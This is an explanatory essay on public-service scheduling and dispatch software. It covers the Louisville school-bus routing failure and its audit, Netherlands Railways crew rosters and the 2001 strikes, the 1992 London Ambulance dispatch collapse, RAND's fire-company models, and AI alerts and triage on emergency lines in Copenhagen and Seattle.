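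Staff had estimated that the choice plan would need 100 to 125 more routes, and expected to start the year with about 550 drivers, not the 650 they wanted. Prismatic Services found no sign that staff shared either estimate with the board. Staff also did not tell the board that some buses would arrive more than 40 minutes after dismissal.

The staff in charge did not know much more about the routes than the board did. In January 2023, AlphaRoute emailed them about a plan with around 570 buses, including a list of start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road through the day. The email mentioned "longer walking distances" and "longer time on bus for students", but it did not give the number of students affected, how much longer their walks and rides would be, or the length of each driver's route. With only the number of buses to judge by, staff could not tell a good plan from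 one that used unrealistic assumptions.

The contracts were also hard to follow. The board often approved AlphaRoute's contracts and amendments in a batch of routine items that members did not discuss unless one of them asked. Board documents listed one $150,000 agreement as a "data privacy agreement", and nobody seems to have given members a running total, which reached $858,167. The district hired AlphaRoute without competition, saying that no other company could do the work. AlphaRoute wrote the letter justifying this, and the auditors found no evidence that staff had looked for alternatives or checked references. Two nearby Ohio cities, Cincinnati and Columbus, had already had trouble with AlphaRoute's routes, and neither was reported to have kept using them.

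### Warnings in July

The district's usual calendar called for finished routes by about July 1, which left a month for corrections. AlphaRoute delivered a first version of the final routes on July 10 and a finished one on about July 17. One of its representatives later told the auditors that the second version was meant to be only about 80% complete. The list of students also kept changing, as more than half of the year's approvals for magnet schools, choice schools and transfers came between May and August.

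Coordinators worked 35 days in a row to repair the routes, mostly by hand. When they added a stop, they might look up the extra driving time on Google Maps or Waze. If another depot ran a child's afternoon trip, they had no easy way to find out which depot it was. Drivers received 30 or more pages of directions instead of the usual 12, and some directions required them to turn around in the middle of a street.

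In the survey, 77% of principals said they had major concerns when they first saw their routes, and nearly all of those with concerns told someone. The district gave principals a shared spreadsheet for reporting problems, but they did not believe anyone at headquarters was compiling the reports. Staff at one school pointed out that some buses would not come until more than an hour after dismissal. Headquarters essentially told them to wait and see what happened on the first day.

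Several days before school opened, the district's leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. They opened on schedule anyway, with the usual number of people staffing the parents' phone line. The district had no fallback plan and had not decided how many schools with late buses would justify delaying the opening. By August, abandoning the new routes would have been difficult because all three reforms depended on them.

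### The argument over the audit

AlphaRoute disputed the audit almost immediately. Its chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that the company had delivered what it intended to be the final package in early May. He said the district then asked for a new solution with new student data, but did not supply the data until mid-June. A June 13 email in which the district sent files labeled as data for the final scenario supports this. But the head of the mapping office had described the May routes to colleagues as a first round, and the auditors concluded that AlphaRoute had provided them so staff could check stop placement. The contract documents set no delivery date, so they cannot be used to determine who was late.

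The more serious dispute is about children who had no bus stop. Soon after the first day, AlphaRoute said that district staff had added 5,000 stops to its solution without updating the travel times or the later runs of the same buses. That would be an increase of about 15%. The auditors replied that many of the added stops corrected omissions in the original routes. They estimated that those routes left out 1,500 students who had kept their old schools and together needed 3,000 morning and afternoon stops. They also found other omissions, including most students at two schools. Hanlon called that last finding "100% untrue" and said that fewer than 100 students had lacked a stop.

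The auditors' estimates for the different kinds of repair add up to 5,018, almost exactly the number of stops added. That match is not conclusive, because neither the company nor the district could tell the auditors why staff had added each stop. The two sides could both be partly right if AlphaRoute counted only the students in the files it had received. Both accounts are also consistent with late buses. If the added stops were necessary but nobody allowed time for them, the original plan was incomplete and drivers could not have completed the corrected routes on time.

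Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) reports that AlphaRoute also accused the auditors of a conflict of interest, because their firm advises school districts on bell times and routes. The firm's founder, Tatia Prieto, answered that it sells neither algorithms nor routing software and had disclosed its other work when it bid. The concern has some basis, because after Prieto presented the audit, several board members expressed interest in hiring the firm to help with the next year's routes. But much of the case against the plan comes from GPS records, AlphaRoute's own spreadsheet and the survey of principals, which don't depend on the auditors' opinion of a competitor. AlphaRoute also complained that the audit revealed proprietary information by printing pictures of its software. Without those pictures, outsiders would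 have found it harder to see the routes for themselves.

The district accepted nearly all the recommendations but criticized Prieto, who had presented them. According to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024), the district's 20-page reply rejected only a proposal to name a manager for each outside contract, which the district said it already did. The reply denied Prieto's claims that staff had not been working on new routes and that they had time to avoid cutting services. Prieto had also described Anne Arundel County in Maryland, one of the firm's clients, as larger but able to manage with fewer drivers. The district objected to the comparison, pointing out that much of that county is water.

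One of the auditors' recommendations that the district accepted was to assign a default school to students who missed the application deadline, so that planners would know earlier where everyone was going. The choice plan had avoided default assignments because people feared they would send children in west Louisville to segregated schools. The district agreed to use the school closer to home as the default and promised that students could transfer later and would have a bus.

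### Fewer buses, fewer riders

The new plan gave families in west Louisville a right to choose a school, but in the autumn of 2023 some lost that choice in practice because the bus route to the school they had chosen was full. Staff directed them to schools that had a bus for their child. One employee recorded 57 requests to change schools for lack of transportation, though the district did not keep a full count.

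The district then proposed ending busing for 14,000 students in magnet schools, traditional schools and some high school career programs, WDRB reported. Prieto told the board in March 2024 that it could improve the routes without cutting services. The chief operations officer, Rob Fulk, who had been promoted after the failure, wrote to board members that the transportation staff had trimmed about as much as they could and needed a decision soon. The board postponed its vote once and approved the cuts in April.

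The district had a procedure for checking the effect of such plans on racial equity. Members of a community committee told Louisville Public Media that the plan failed the check at their November and February meetings. In March, senior district officials carried out the check themselves and passed the plan. A civil rights suit over the loss of busing followed in 2024, and in March 2025 the district restored part of the service.

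Cutting riders made the routing problem easier but did not show that anyone had learned to solve it. It also shifted the burden to families who could not drive their children to school and had to give up either the program or much of their working day. The spreadsheet had already assigned magnet students the longest rides and the worst start times because they had chosen their schools.

### The state's examination

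In 2024 Kentucky's legislature ordered a wider examination of the district, covering July 2022 to June 2025. It cost $1.5 million, and the state auditor, Allison Ball, published it on June 30, 2026. Her office's *Auditor Ball Releases JCPS Special Examination Outlining a Roadmap for the Future* (2026) reports two findings that bear on the bus failure. Employees feared retaliation, as some had told the first auditors, and the former superintendent, Marty Pollio, had controlled the internal audit process and reviewed and filtered its information. A board member, Linda Duncan, told WDRB that members had not received information they should have had.

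The second finding raises the question of whether the earlier audit was softened, since the consultants had coordinated their work with the district's director of internal audit. Their report is severe, however, and shows little sign of this. The state's findings are also a better explanation than any flaw in the routing software for why the warnings of July 2023 had so little effect. But the state's examination mostly concerns budgets, staffing and teaching, and is not a second technical review of the routes. The only item about buses in the auditor's published list of notable findings is about student behavior.

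Brian Yearwood, who became superintendent in 2025, wrote in response that he had inherited a "loss of community trust following transportation disruptions" (Horsley, 2026, *Kentucky auditor releases special examination of JCPS after GOP lawmakers requested it*). Families still sometimes need outside help to correct a route. In August 2026 the district moved a sixth grader's stop from the family's driveway to a road the family considered unsafe. It blamed a mapping error and moved the stop back less than 24 hours after a television station reported the complaint (Schanie, *JCPS blames mapping error for moving 6th grader's bus stop*).

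## Netherlands Railways: train crew shifts and the 2001 strikes

In 2001, train crews at Netherlands Railways (NS) went on strike over new shifts they disliked. The dispute ended with staff helping to write the rules that the scheduling software had to follow, whereas in Louisville almost nobody who ran the buses had a say in the routes. NS, whose only shareholder was the state, had about 3,000 drivers and 3,500 conductors at 29 depots.

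### Covering every trip

Crew scheduling begins when the timetable is ready. Planners divide each train's journey into trips and combine them into duties. A duty is the sequence of trips one person works in a day, starting and ending at their home depot. Kroon and Fischetti (2000), in *Crew Scheduling for Netherlands Railways*, list the main limits at the time. A duty could last at most nine and a half hours. A duty longer than five and a half hours needed a meal break of at least 30 minutes, with no more than five and a half hours before or after the break. Changing trains required 25 minutes. Each depot also had to keep its average duty under eight hours. The depots then arranged the duties into weekly rosters with enough rest between them.

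The planner needs the cheapest set of duties that covers every trip, a problem that mathematicians call set covering. Each possible duty has a cost *c* and a value *x*, which is 1 if the plan includes the duty and 0 if it does not. The program minimizes

*c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ

on condition that, for every trip, the *x* values of the duties containing it add up to at least 1.

Take an invented case with three trips. Duty A contains trips 1 and 2 and costs 10, duty B contains trips 2 and 3 and costs 9, and duty C contains only trip 3 and costs 6. Writing A, B and C for the three *x* values, the program minimizes 10A + 9B + 6C, where

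- A ≥ 1 (trip 1)
- A + B ≥ 1 (trip 2)
- B + C ≥ 1 (trip 3)

Only duty A contains trip 1, so the plan must include it. The plan must also include B or C to cover trip 3. C is cheaper, so the best plan is A and C, at a cost of 16.

Now suppose that A and C both belong to the depot in The Hague, B belongs to another depot, and trips 1 and 3 are on a line where passengers often threaten staff. A rule that no depot may have more than one duty on that line adds the constraint A + C ≤ 1. The best plan becomes A and B, at a cost of 19, and one of the two crews rides trip 2 as passengers. Sharing the unpleasant work adds 3 to the cost of the plan, and the planner can calculate this before anyone agrees to the rule.

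A typical weekday at NS involved about 14,000 trips and more than 1,000 duties for drivers alone. There were far too many possible duties to list, so NS's program, TURNI, generated promising ones as it ran, chose a set from them and used the result to look for better ones. *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* (Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues, 2004) describes a run for one Tuesday that found a schedule with 971 duties after four hours and one with 965 after almost fifteen.

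### Circles around the church

Passengers and politicians were complaining about delays and crowded trains. When a crew changes trains often, one late arrival can delay later departures throughout the day. NS therefore planned to have crews work fewer routes and, in principle, change trains only at their meal break. It also expected crews who knew a line well to serve its passengers better. Staff called the new duties "circles around the church", after a Dutch expression for a short trip around the neighborhood.

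Management admitted that the plan was also meant to curb unrest by tying activists to fixed routes and regions, according to *Agreement reached at Dutch Railways, while further privatisation is halted* (2001), an article from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions.

NS's planners knew that monotony was a risk. Six months before the roster began, Kroon and Fischetti wrote that variety was a key issue in whether crews would accept their duties. Under the rules they describe, most longer duties had to include at least two of the following: more than one line, more than one type of train, and more than one part of the network. But this rule applied to each day separately, and another rule generally gave a line only to depots where some of its trains started or ended. A driver could therefore have two lines in every duty and still work the same few lines all year.

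Limiting lines to certain depots also concentrated the dangerous work. The Hague's crews did all the work on the line through Zoetermeer, which had a lot of passenger aggression.

### A rejected deal and an imposed roster

The main unions had accepted the reorganization in 1999 and agreed on its details in January 2001, despite wildcat strikes by groups of drivers and conductors. In March their members rejected the agreement. The transport minister appointed a two-man arbitration committee, which advised NS to postpone the roster until it had restarted talks with staff. NS refused, and the committee gave up. Eurofound's *Rail unions threaten strikes as arbitration fails* (2001) reports that the union federation CNV then went to court and lost because the judges accepted that it was too late to change the plan.

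Strikes brought the trains to a standstill in the first half of April. The largest union, FNV Bondgenoten, went first, and the independent drivers' and conductors' union, VVMC, followed a week later. On April 23, NS reached a deal with FNV and CNV, described in Eurofound's *New agreement reached at Dutch railways* (2001). The roster would start on June 10 as planned, but the works council, which represents employees inside the company, could draw up an alternative. The alternative could not cost more, and it had to reduce delays and allow for more passengers. If NS rejected it, the matter would go to binding arbitration.

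FNV's members rejected this deal too, at a meeting that only 10% of them attended, according to Eurofound's *Strikes in healthcare and docks while rail agreement is rejected* (2001). NS went ahead with the support of CNV and VVMC, which had at first opposed the deal. The first day passed quietly, but Eurofound's *New roster introduced at Dutch Railways despite rejection by largest union* (2001) reports that NS took various lines out of service every day that June for lack of trains and staff. The works council estimated that 25% to 30% of operating staff were absent, while management put the figure at about 15%.

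### Sharing Sweet and Sour

The works council hired two consulting firms, one with experience of social conflicts and the other, ORTEC, with expertise in logistics. The project team talked to 700 employees across all depots, and they mostly asked for more variety. It then randomly selected 300 employees, who met in groups of 75 for several two-day conferences.

Meanwhile, ORTEC and NS's own logistics department translated the conferences' preferences into parameters and ran TURNI hundreds of times. For each proposal they reported the number of duties (which largely determines cost), the number of changes between trains (which affects delays), and the number of routes and train types per depot. The conferences used these figures to revise their proposals. In May 2002 the works council chose Sharing Sweet and Sour, one of five remaining options. Management accepted it after negotiating the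 exact limits, using further runs to see what each would cost.

Sweet work meant varied routes and Intercity trains, and sour work mainly meant old trains and lines with a lot of aggression. The new rules set a minimum number of routes for each depot and a maximum share of work on aggressive lines. They also capped the standard deviation of such shares, to limit the differences between depots. The planners measured monotony by dividing the number of routes a crew member covers in a duty by the number of different routes. Someone who covers 12 routes in a day, but only three different ones, scores 4. The average score had to be below 2.7 for the whole company and below 3.0 at each depot.

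To fit the formula, a limit on an average must be restated as a limit on a sum. To keep a depot's average duty at eight hours or less, planners count each duty as its length minus eight and require the depot's total to be no more than zero. A nine-hour duty counts as +1 and a seven-hour duty as −1, so one offsets the other. A cap on the share of working time spent on aggressive lines works the same way. If the cap is 50%, a six-hour duty with five hours on such lines is two hours over its share, and the depot's other duties must together be at least two hours under theirs.

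Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that some depots may have less sweet work than before. The Hague's crews still did most of the Zoetermeer work, but crews from other depots now had to do some of it.

### Savings and delays

NS introduced the rules in December 2002. Abbink and colleagues report that the rules reduced crew costs by about $4.8 million a year, or 1.2%. This figure is based on the 2004 timetable, which had 3.2% more work than the 2003 timetable. The planners found a schedule that needed only 1.2% more duties, a saving of about 2%, or more than $7 million. Management gave up part of this saving to make the schedules more acceptable to crews, which left $4.8 million.

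But the new rules were already in force in 2003, so this comparison cannot show that they were cheaper than the circles around the church. The saving more likely came from better use of TURNI, and the busier timetable may also have left fewer gaps in people's duties.

Punctuality rose from about 80% to 85%, counting trains up to three minutes late as on time. Abbink and colleagues attribute the rise partly to more motivated crews, but also mention newer trains and better track maintenance. The rise suggests that NS could improve punctuality without fixed routes, but it doesn't prove that variety helped.

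Four of the five authors had a stake in the project. Abbink and Kroon worked for NS, Timmer for ORTEC and Fischetti for the company that developed TURNI. The paper includes no survey of crews to support its claim about motivation. It does report that traffic controllers complained that the more complicated duties were harder to rebuild after a serious disruption.

NS later studied that problem in its *Rapport onderzoek inzetmodel* (2016), which describes tests of three kinds of schedule on 20 blockages of the network. When controllers rearranged duties by hand, they recovered best with crews who shuttled between two stations, but such a schedule would need over 20% more staff. With software to rearrange the duties, the Sweet and Sour schedule did about as well as the shuttle schedule did by hand. NS kept the rules and invested in the software.

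### Why the crews could bargain

The mediators could only advise, and the court had ruled for NS. The strikes won the works council the right to propose an alternative roster, though they did not stop the original one. This was more than twenty years before European rules on algorithmic task allocation at work. The prospect of binding arbitration also gave NS a reason to take the alternative seriously. Few groups that object to a public body's software have comparable power. Boston's parents could make the district withdraw a plan, but they could not halt bus service until the district agreed to a new one.

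It also helped that the main grievances could be measured. The crews wanted variety and a fair division of dangerous work, and both sides could check a schedule against a repetition score or a percentage. Scheduling constraints could not resolve every complaint, such as the fear among staff that the roster was part of a hidden plan to privatize unprofitable lines.

Passengers took no part in these talks, and only the conditions in the April deal protected them. In a column in the Dutch economics journal ESB, Jonkhoff (2001) argued that the fixed routes made crews worse off but management and passengers better off. He wanted closer government supervision, because he did not expect the unions to look after the public interest.

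Workers can also contest a scheduling parameter without a full strike. In September 2026, the Canadian union Unifor (2026) announced that bus drivers in Vancouver would take their full breaks at the end of certain routes, instead of giving them up to recover lost time. The union says the scheduled running times are unsafe. If they are too short, the drivers' missed breaks had been hiding the error, and under the new policy buses would run late instead.

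### Fair on average

Crews raised the old complaint again in 2016, while Sharing Sweet and Sour was still in force. They stopped work at Amsterdam's main station because they feared the next year's schedule would bring back the circles around the church. NS denied this but conceded that the schedule had too little variety and promised changes, according to NL Times' *NS promises more work variety for train drivers, conductors* (2016). In December, DutchNews.nl's *Train strike planned for Friday due to ‘monotonous’ work* (2016) reported that VVMC had called a strike at three depots over work that was still "too monotonous", but the strike did not go ahead.

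A schedule can follow the rules and still leave many people with monotonous or unpleasant work. *Optimising Fair Work Allocation* (van Rossum, 2025), a doctoral thesis partly funded by NS, points out that the rules apply to each depot as a whole and guarantee nothing to individuals. Under the current 50% cap on aggressive lines, half of a depot's conductors could spend 80% of their time on those lines if the other half spent 20%. The rules also apply to a standard schedule for the year, and NS changes the actual duties to accommodate maintenance and events.

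The thesis tests limits for each person over several months. Every day, the program calculates how much sour work each conductor has done, then adds a penalty for giving more to anyone near or over a limit. On real NS data, with up to 572 conductors, it satisfied the limits for an average of 95.2% of them, compared with 86.7% when it built the duties first and then assigned them to people. NS was considering such a system in 2025.

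Bargaining over the schedule has continued. Under a 2025 agreement, staff over 63 can ask to be excused from night shifts if operations permit, according to WageIndicator's *Pay deal for railway workers* (2025). Planners can override the exemption because of that condition, which makes it a preference rather than a constraint.

NS's agreements with staff require extra conductors or security patrols on late trains, with arrangements that vary by night. NS proposed to end these fixed requirements and use data to decide when and where to send the staff. In a letter to the company, *Overleg inzet model sociale veiligheid* (2026), the union FNV refused to cooperate until NS had enough security staff, and said that NS had not made clear how the change would make anyone safer. FNV suggested that NS restore 250 conductor duties and possibly use data to place them, but it also wanted a veto for the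 staff representative in the talks on safety.

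## London and New York: dispatching ambulances and closing fire companies

Crews at Netherlands Railways argued over their shifts for more than a year, but someone who calls an ambulance has no time to contest a decision. Choosing a vehicle takes a few minutes at most, and winning an appeal later doesn't help a patient who was sent the wrong one. Callers depend on people who test the dispatch system beforehand and on dispatchers who can overrule it during the call. Recordings and inquiries can later establish what happened, but mainly for the benefit of future callers.

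The London Ambulance Service began full use of a new dispatch system at 7 a.m. on October 26, 1992, and stopped using it the following afternoon. South West Thames Regional Health Authority, which oversaw the service, commissioned an inquiry from the head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former chief conciliator of labor disputes. They reported three months later, in the *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

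### Sending the nearest ambulance

London's ambulance service covered about 600 square miles and took up to 1,600 emergency calls a day. Under the old method, call takers wrote the details on paper forms, which a conveyor belt carried across the control room. An allocator for one of three divisions then picked an ambulance, using radio reports and notes on each vehicle. The national standard allowed three minutes for the whole process.

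With the new system, the call taker typed in the details and the software proposed the nearest ambulance that it listed as available. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could send it at once. Other calls went to a human allocator. The software applied a fixed rule to one call at a time, rather than comparing whole plans as the bus and train programs did.

The rule works only if the list of ambulances is right. Suppose ambulance A is 3 minutes from a patient and ambulance B is 9 minutes away. A's crew has just finished a job, but the message saying so never arrived. The software therefore still lists A as busy and proposes B. Since 9 minutes is within the limit, the call taker sends B, and no allocator gets a chance to notice that A is free. The patient waits 6 minutes longer than necessary. B's area also loses its ambulance, so the next patient there may wait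 longer.

Each ambulance carried a tracking device, and its crew pressed buttons on a terminal to report each stage of a job. Both sources of data often failed. Radio blackspots blocked signals, and the channels became overloaded when shifts changed. Crews sometimes forgot to press the buttons at difficult scenes, or took a different vehicle from the one the software had assigned. Until October 1992, an error in a formula also made the software miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. The inquiry concluded that most bad allocations came from wrong data about vehicles' positions and statuses, though the allocation program also had faults.

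### How the errors multiplied

Few calls came in early on the first morning, and staff could cope with the mistakes. As calls increased, each wrong entry made others more likely. When the software listed too few ambulances as available, it proposed more distant ones, and calculating the longer journeys slowed it down. If a crew's status reports did not arrive in the expected order, a call that already had an ambulance went back on the waiting list, and some incidents got several ambulances.

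The software also produced exception messages, alerts that staff had to resolve. Unresolved alerts generated more alerts, and new ones pushed old ones off the top of the screen. At one point someone cleared the whole queue to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance on the way.

People called again when their ambulances were late, and there were too few call takers to keep up. The average wait for an answer peaked at about 10 minutes. Crews who arrived late faced an angry public, and the inquiry thought the crews' frustration may have led them to press the buttons in the wrong order or take the wrong vehicle, which put more errors into the system.

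Managers suggested that the two days had been unusually busy. In Parliament, the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, blamed "exceptional circumstances" (Hansard, 1992). But the service carried fewer patients on each day than the October average, and after allowing for repeat calls, the inquiry found that call numbers were only 6% above average. The breakdown itself had caused most of the surge in calls. By February, Bottomley was telling Parliament of "a series of failures on all sides" (Hansard, 1993).

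Nobody had made a relevant change to the software in the weeks before the collapse. For months, staff had worked with a printed copy of each call, and allocators had sat with radio operators and overridden the software where necessary. On October 26, managers took away the paper, separated the allocators from the radio operators, and told staff to keep voice radio to a minimum. They also began assigning ambulances across London as a whole. The timing suggests that staff had been correcting many errors by hand. But the switch to citywide assignment came on the same day, so it is hard to say how much losing those corrections contributed to the collapse.

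The computer crashed only on November 4, when the service was again printing calls and choosing ambulances by hand. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory every time an ambulance went out, and after three weeks there was none left. The backup did not take over because the supplier had set it up only for the paperless version of the system. Staff listened to the voice tapes to confirm that they had accounted for every call, then went back to pen and paper. The crash caused little disruption and did less harm than the two days in which the software had largely worked as its designers intended. This was partly because it happened shortly after 2 a.m. and partly because staff could work without the computer.

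### Warnings and the lowest bid

The service's managers were under heavy pressure to improve response times and saw the system as the best way to do it. Their consultants, Arthur Andersen, had advised allowing 19 months and £1.5 million for a ready-made system, and considerably more for a custom one. Managers chose a custom system, kept a budget of about £1.5 million and gave suppliers 11 months. Most of the suppliers they met questioned the deadline, but managers told them all it was not negotiable.

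The winning bid, £937,463, was about £700,000 below the next one and included only £35,000 for the dispatch software. The authority's rules required the service to take the lowest bid unless there was good reason not to. The software firm, Systems Options, had worked for emergency services before, but only on administrative systems, and the paper that went to the board did not make this clear. A fire service that had used the firm doubted that it could continue to deliver on time, but board members said nobody told them about this reference. London's competition was mostly about price and the Louisville district held none, so neither board learned enough about the supplier to judge the risk.

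A better supplier would probably not have saved the plan. The inquiry thought that no software house could have delivered a workable system in the time allowed.

The service did not act on several warnings. Rival bidders doubted that the radio network could carry the load, and nobody calculated whether it could. In March 1992 the service's systems manager reported that the communications software was failing almost daily and that no one had tested the network at full volume. The board had asked for this review but never received it. On October 26 the system had 81 known problems outstanding, including two in a category that the service defined as making the system unfit for operation until fixed.

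Ambulance crews had little say in the design, partly because their unions were at first reluctant to take part. Managers hoped the software would end the custom of letting crews and stations decide which vehicle to send. The inquiry called this hope naive, since crews could still send a different vehicle or fail to report. Don Page, who led the inquiry, criticized managers for not listening to what staff had observed, according to the catalogue entry for a radio interview, Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993). Managers repeatedly accused crews of deliberately misusing the equipment. The inquiry found only circumstantial evidence of this and thought it was at most one cause among many.

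The board's chairman resigned when the report appeared. The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* describes calls that disappeared or reached an answering machine, and ambulances that took several hours to arrive. The authority that commissioned the inquiry also drew criticism for accepting "fairly bland assurances" from the service's chief executive and never ordering an independent technical review.

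### What the inquiry could say about deaths

News reports said the breakdown might have led to 20 deaths, and a union said the untested computer had "directly led to patients dying". The inquiry left it to the coroners' courts to decide whether a late ambulance had caused a death, because only they could do so. The courts had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the service in any of them. The inquiry asked the news media to make this clear.

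Those verdicts do not show that the delays were harmless. To blame a delay, a coroner needs evidence that the patient would have lived if help had come sooner, which is often impossible to know. Comparing survival on those two days with other days would avoid that problem, but two days may include too few cases to reveal a real effect. The inquiry was certain only that the delays caused a great deal of distress.

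### Automation last

The inquiry and everyone it consulted still wanted the service to have a computerized system. The inquiry proposed introducing the replacement in three phases over up to four years. In the first, computers would take calls, look up addresses and print the details for human allocators. In the second, allocators would see reliable ambulance positions on a screen and choose which ambulances to send. In the third, the software could suggest ambulances. The 1992 plan had begun by letting call takers send a suggested ambulance without an allocator. The inquiry would allow this only after everyone had complete confidence in the suggestions, and only within a limit such as 10 minutes.

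According to Hansard (1994), the government was investing a further £14.8 million in the service that year, almost ten times the price of the failed system. The dispatch system failed again on New Year's Day 2017. That time the London Ambulance Service investigated the failure itself and published its *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017).

### New York and the square root

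In New York in the 1970s, the dispute was about how many fire companies (crews with an engine or ladder truck) the city should keep and where. Analysts at RAND, a research organization, modeled how far and how long companies would have to travel.

Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, found that the average distance to a fire falls with the square root of the number of locations where companies are stationed. In symbols,

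*D* = *k* √(*A* / *n*)

where *D* is the average distance, *A* the area of the district, *n* the number of companies at separate stations, and *k* a constant that depends on the streets. The reason is geometric. If four companies share 12 square miles, each covers 3, a square about 1.73 miles wide. If the city closes one, each of the other three covers 4 square miles, a square 2 miles wide. Distances grow in proportion to the width, by about 15%.

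A company that is already fighting a fire cannot answer the next alarm. The model in *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* allows for this by replacing *n* with *n* − *λS*, where *λ* is the number of alarms per hour and *S* is the average total of company-hours that each alarm takes up. The product *λS* is the average number of busy companies. With the square-root rule, closing one company out of four has very different effects depending on how busy the district is:

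| Companies busy on average | Available before closure | Available after closure | Increase in average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 15% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 22% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 41% |

Travel time rises more slowly than distance. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* reports a field experiment in New York that supported a simple physical model. In the model, an engine on a short trip spends the whole journey speeding up and slowing down, so its travel time is proportional to the square root of the distance. On such trips, 15% more distance adds about 7% to the time. The experiment also found that traffic and the hour of day had only minor effects on average speed.

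Critics said that the analysts had mishandled averages and busy companies, and that burned-out districts had suffered so the city could save money. The analysts have a good answer to the charge about busy companies, because their published formula subtracts those companies from the number available. Used properly, the formula gives a reason against closing companies where there are many fires. Anyone who knows a district's area, companies, alarms and service times can also repeat the calculation.

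The criticism about averages is stronger. Fires come in clusters, and subtracting the average number of busy companies does not fully account for this. If a district has four companies available half the time and two the other half, the average is three, but the average distance to a fire is about 5% longer than if three were always available. In the worst hours no companies may be available, and the formula cannot be used to estimate the distance.

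An average also gives every minute of delay the same weight. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* found that in nine of the ten cases it examined, the share of fires that were already serious when companies arrived rose with the distance the companies travelled. In wood-frame buildings and others that were not fireproof, the share typically rose by about 5% per mile. A plan that minimizes average travel time would treat a minute's delay the same for these buildings as for a fireproof office, unless the planners gave these buildings more weight.

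This evidence does not settle who was responsible for the closures. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) says that the city's recent changes in the number and location of companies were "based partially on this analysis". City officials may therefore have made the decisive choices, but the analysts cannot disclaim all influence. Kolesar later stressed the influence of such work in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004), which names emergency services as an area where management science has had a significant effect.

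The methods are still in use. When New York's fire department listed 20 companies for closure in 2011, average response times were among its criteria. ISO, which rates American fire services, estimates travel times with a RAND equation, according to *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*, a guide for local officials from the Tennessee agency MTAS. The guide recommends planning for the first engine to arrive within 240 seconds on 90% of responses. Unlike an average, such a target at least limits how many people can wait longer.

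### Copenhagen: alerts that changed little

Researchers later studied an earlier step in dispatching, working out from the call what is wrong with the patient. In a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher needs to recognize the emergency quickly and tell the caller how to give CPR. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether a machine-learning model could help. During each call in Copenhagen, the model updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate crossed a threshold, a computer decided at random whether to show the dispatcher an alert.

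The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Because of downtime, the model processed only three quarters of the 226,130 calls. The researchers randomized 5,242 suspected arrests, but most were false alarms, and after exclusions 654 confirmed arrests remained. Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert, and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. This difference could easily be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

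Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with the dispatchers' 77.5%. In the group that saw alerts, it was on average 20 seconds faster, and dispatchers would have caught the 22 arrests they missed if they had followed every alert. But they had reasons for caution, because about four in five alerts were false and, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, the tool gave no explanation of its predictions. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that following every alert would have identified 54 more arrests but sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest.

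The trial could not have found the benefit it was designed to detect, though a smaller benefit remains possible. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a 10-point improvement, but dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so they could gain at most 9.5 points. That recognition rate was so high partly because the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, which were probably easier for people to recognize as well.

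*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025), a review, is more optimistic and describes "clear potential" for machine learning to help dispatchers. It cites an analysis of 108,607 past calls from Copenhagen. This kind of analysis can show how well a model detects cardiac arrests, but not whether dispatchers will act on its alerts.

### AI on emergency lines in 2026

A survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, reported in *Survey* (Carey, 2026), found that 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure includes both centers that rely on AI during live calls and centers that are only considering it. Respondents favored starting with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

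A regional 911 center in Massachusetts planned to phase in AI for non-emergency calls, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). New Orleans uses AI to screen some duplicate calls about car crashes when no call taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). Repeat calls helped bring down London's system, so screening them could be useful, but the AI must not mistake a second crash nearby for the first.

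Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, revealed that software from the Danish company Corti had been analyzing all of Seattle's 911 medical calls as they happened since December 2023. When the software identifies a call as suitable for a nurse line, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller there instead of sending an ambulance right away. The city's ambulance contractor runs the nurse line from Texas. Callers did not know about the software, which had undergone no public review.

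A false prompt in Seattle can delay an ambulance for someone who needs it, whereas a false alert in Copenhagen could send one to someone who did not. The usual response-time standards do not apply to patients on the nurse line, and the city was not tracking how long they waited. In 2022, before the prompts began, a dispatcher transferred a retiree to the nurse line. She waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance and died in her apartment without receiving care. Her estate is suing.

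The fire department's main safeguard is that dispatchers make the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. They do seem to have taken notice of the prompts. Corti's publicity credited the prompts with a 50% increase in transfers, which the department corrected to 32%. But more transfers are an improvement only if the right calls are transferred, and the department had no figures on how the AI affected patients. The department had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, but its medical director, Michael Sayre, said this did not happen. Even so, Sayre said in 2025 that the system had proved it could work and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls.

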